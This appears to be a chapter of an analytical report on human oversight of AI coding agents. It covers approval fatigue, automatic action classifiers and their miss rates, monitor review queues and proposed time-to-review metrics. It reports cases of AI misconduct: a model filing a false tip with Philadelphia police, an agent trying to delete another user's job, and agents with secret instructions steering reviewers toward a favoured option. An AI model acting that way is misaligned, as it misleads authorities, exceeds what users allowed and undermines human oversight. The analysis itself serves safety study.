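Pauses also slow the work down. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a statement by Anthropic that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If all that waiting disappeared and nothing else changed, the same work would take a fifth of the time. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to remove such pauses. A developer may be doing something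 else in the meantime, so the waiting isn't all wasted, but the delay will still matter to a company racing its competitors.

An organisation can avoid most of the waiting by having agents pause for review only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents and classed 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would pause 4 times instead of 500. However, Claude did the classifying. The same command can also be harmless on a computer with a backup and disastrous on one without, so each organisation would have to draw up its own list of actions that require review.

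### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous.

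Anthropic then tested whether reviewers would refuse a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more requests.

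Claude Code waits for an answer, so the testers had no time limit. They could have finished nearly all of these reviews in time, yet six out of seven testers approved the command. Pausing an agent gives people enough time to review a request but doesn't ensure that they read it.

Developers may be more careful with their own work than the testers, who used a study environment and had no files of their own to lose. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert. The drop from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit, but it could partly reflect which testers reached the later requests, because people who click quickly see more of them.

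Developers also receive too many requests to read each one carefully. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Reading 200 requests at one minute each would take three hours and twenty minutes, so the capacity condition fails for anyone who also has to program.

The company published the experiment to explain why it was changing the default. Since August, new sessions on most plans run in "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Given the same 1,053 commands, the software blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that it let through, so adding a tester behind the automatic check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer this inattentive adds almost nothing, although one who read every remaining request might add a good deal.

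Willison (2026), a software blogger, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence than its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes, people may choose manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the harm.

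Users pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Some of the plan rejections must be matters of taste, because a user can dislike a plan that contains no mistake. Still, reviewing a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and the user makes it before anything has happened. Plan review is therefore probably the better use of a person's time, as long as something else checks the commands, since an agent can carry out a sensible plan with a destructive command.

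### What changes with experience

People give an AI agent more freedom as they get used to it. In Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods from when Claude starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

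Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. On the ten-level scale, these users have moved from ask-first to roughly level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person. They don't have a veto window, because the agent doesn't wait before each action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, in which a person can read about 180 words. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Someone who comes back at the end of such a turn has 45 minutes of machine work to check at once. Since then, auto mode has let Claude work nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

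More frequent interruptions are only weak evidence of better safety checks. When Claude sorted a sample of interruptions by cause, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who know exactly what they want will interrupt more for such reasons. The comparison by experience is also imperfect because anyone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is a heavy user and may have wanted more automation from the start.

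People are less involved in agents' actions when tasks are harder. On the simplest tasks, 87% of actions by customers' agents had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops give a person time to think even if they haven't spotted a problem. But they help only if the agent is unsure in the cases where it is wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments.

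Many users had also removed the requests altogether. Anthropic reported in August that 49.5% of active command-line users had created standing approvals for some commands by June 2026. Limits approved in advance can substitute well for individual reviews, but many of these approvals allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Ask-first was Claude Code's official autonomy level, but a large share of users no longer worked that way in practice.

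### From a flag to a repair

When agents work without asking, companies rely on software monitors that read records of the agents' work and flag suspicious cases for people. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report their *time-to-review-and-patch*, the sum of three delays:

time-to-review-and-patch = (action to flag) + (flag to human review) + (review to repair).

Their written definition counts only the time people take after a monitor has correctly flagged a problem, so it leaves out the first delay. Both versions are useful, because the full sum measures how long the agent could go on doing harm and the last two terms measure how long people take to respond.

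The best public example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Almost nine tenths of the total time therefore passed after the review began. If the agent took one action every ten seconds, it could have taken 900 more during the review. A single incident that a company chose to publish may not be typical.

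Anthropic has reported that its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is newly in use. A week is soon enough to notice a pattern and change how the company uses the model, but too late to stop a particular action. Anthropic has given no comparable figure for repairs.

**Signs of overload.** Pistillo and colleagues argue that a lengthening time-to-review-and-patch would warn governments that reviewers can't keep up. The simple queue model supports this. Suppose a team can review 60 flags a week. If 50 arrive each week, the average flag takes about 17 hours from arrival to completed review. If 58 arrive, it takes three and a half days. A 16% rise in flags makes this time five times as long, even though the team still narrowly meets the capacity condition. The measure would give some warning before the backlog starts to grow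 without limit.

In a serious incident, the backlog could grow suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine a company that reviews about 50 cases a week receiving 5,000 flags, which would take nearly two years to clear. They acknowledge that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Flags from a single incident would probably also be similar, so a reviewer might stop all the agents involved after reading only a few flags.

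Like the sepsis lead times, the proposed measure covers only the cases that reach the end of the process. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them after software has filtered and summarised the rest. A company could review those 50 within an hour and report an excellent time while the other 99,950 included serious cases that no person had reviewed. It could also shorten the time by letting software close more flags. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to separately report the flags that agents resolve without a person. Companies should also publish the size of the backlog and the age of the oldest open case.

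Only one or two in every thousand records are flagged. On these figures, human safety reviewers see about one in every one to two million records. At OpenAI, published figures imply that between 1 and 10 of every 100,000 internal coding sessions went to human review. These counts understate how much people see because they leave out engineers who check their own agents' work. But Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, more than anyone can watch closely.

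Low coverage would matter less if the right cases reached the reviewers. Kaiser's hospitals also raised no alert for most patients, but Kaiser knew its threshold caught 49% of those who would deteriorate. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the human reviewers behind the monitors at any company. They propose planting flaws across all the agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the reviewers.

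### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and it filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

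The police found the tip in the website's records, which listed it as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Landymore (2026) reports that they complained that the company had not told them about it for months (*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*). The department said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

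In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic described the real-world impact of this kind of case as minimal. It said it had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. According to Fortune, the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

### Hospital lessons that carry over

Organisations that use agents can count the requests each reviewer receives, as the better hospital programmes do. The count should cover all of a person's agents, because five agents that each ask 20 times a day produce 100 requests. In the planted-command experiment, the refusal rate was about 5% with just 50 requests in one session. A team that set a daily limit would have to choose which requests to send for review, and those for irreversible actions are the obvious candidates.

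They can also time each stage separately. A company that tracked only the time to first review would have recorded the OpenAI incident as a success, because someone was looking at it within three minutes. The published times don't explain why the run then continued for so long. On hospital wards, staff who had recognised the danger often waited for another test or a senior colleague, and a company should find out whether its own reviewers do the same.

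If they do, the remedy is to let reviewers stop an agent without asking anyone. A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken call to a rapid response team, because the agent can resume where it left off and stopping it doesn't take a doctor away from other patients. Stopping a long computing job or a service customers depend on does more harm. For these, the company needs someone on duty with the authority to decide, and a drill to check that the stop works.

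Developers also need to decide what an agent does by default when no one responds in time. Claude Code stops and asks a person when its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running unattended, the program ends the run, as Anthropic explained in March. In August, the company chose a similar default for its own tests. When a monitor flags an attempt to leave the test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

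Stopping is a good default in these settings because a delay does little harm. If a harmful action would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless delay, then under the expected-loss rule the agent should stop when more than about one in 1,000 such actions would be harmful. The same default could be dangerous for an agent that keeps something running, such as a hospital's drug orders, where stopping itself does harm.

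### Where agents differ from sepsis models

A sepsis model predicts one condition, and researchers have compared its predictions with the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of patients. The error rates of checks on agents depend heavily on the test. Anthropic's automatic check missed 11% of the planted commands. After improvements, it missed 7% of a set of artificial attacks that Apollo Research designed to defeat it. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. None of these tests measures how often an ordinary request is harmful, which is the most important input to the expected-loss rule.

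Agents' actions are also much more varied. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert repeats the same few measurements each time and becomes quicker. In one case Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer would have had to find out whose job it was, which is a different task from checking a payment or a change to a web page. The average review time across all requests is therefore a poor guide to any one of them, and organisations would do better to measure R separately for each type of action.

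An agent can also influence its reviewer in a way that a risk score can't, because the agent both describes the options and chooses among them. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The paper doesn't give the share who would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. But reviewers who rely on the agent's own summary to save time may lose the independent check that review is meant to provide. Reading the underlying files instead would make R longer.

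Measurements of agents also go out of date quickly. Hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model for years, long enough for outsiders to find its faults. Anthropic's study of autonomy covers late 2025 and early 2026, and the company has released several new models since. A new model may make fewer mistakes, or make mistakes that reviewers haven't learned to recognise, while users carry over habits from the old one. Companies would have to repeat the tests with planted errors after each major release, with the people who do the everyday reviewing.
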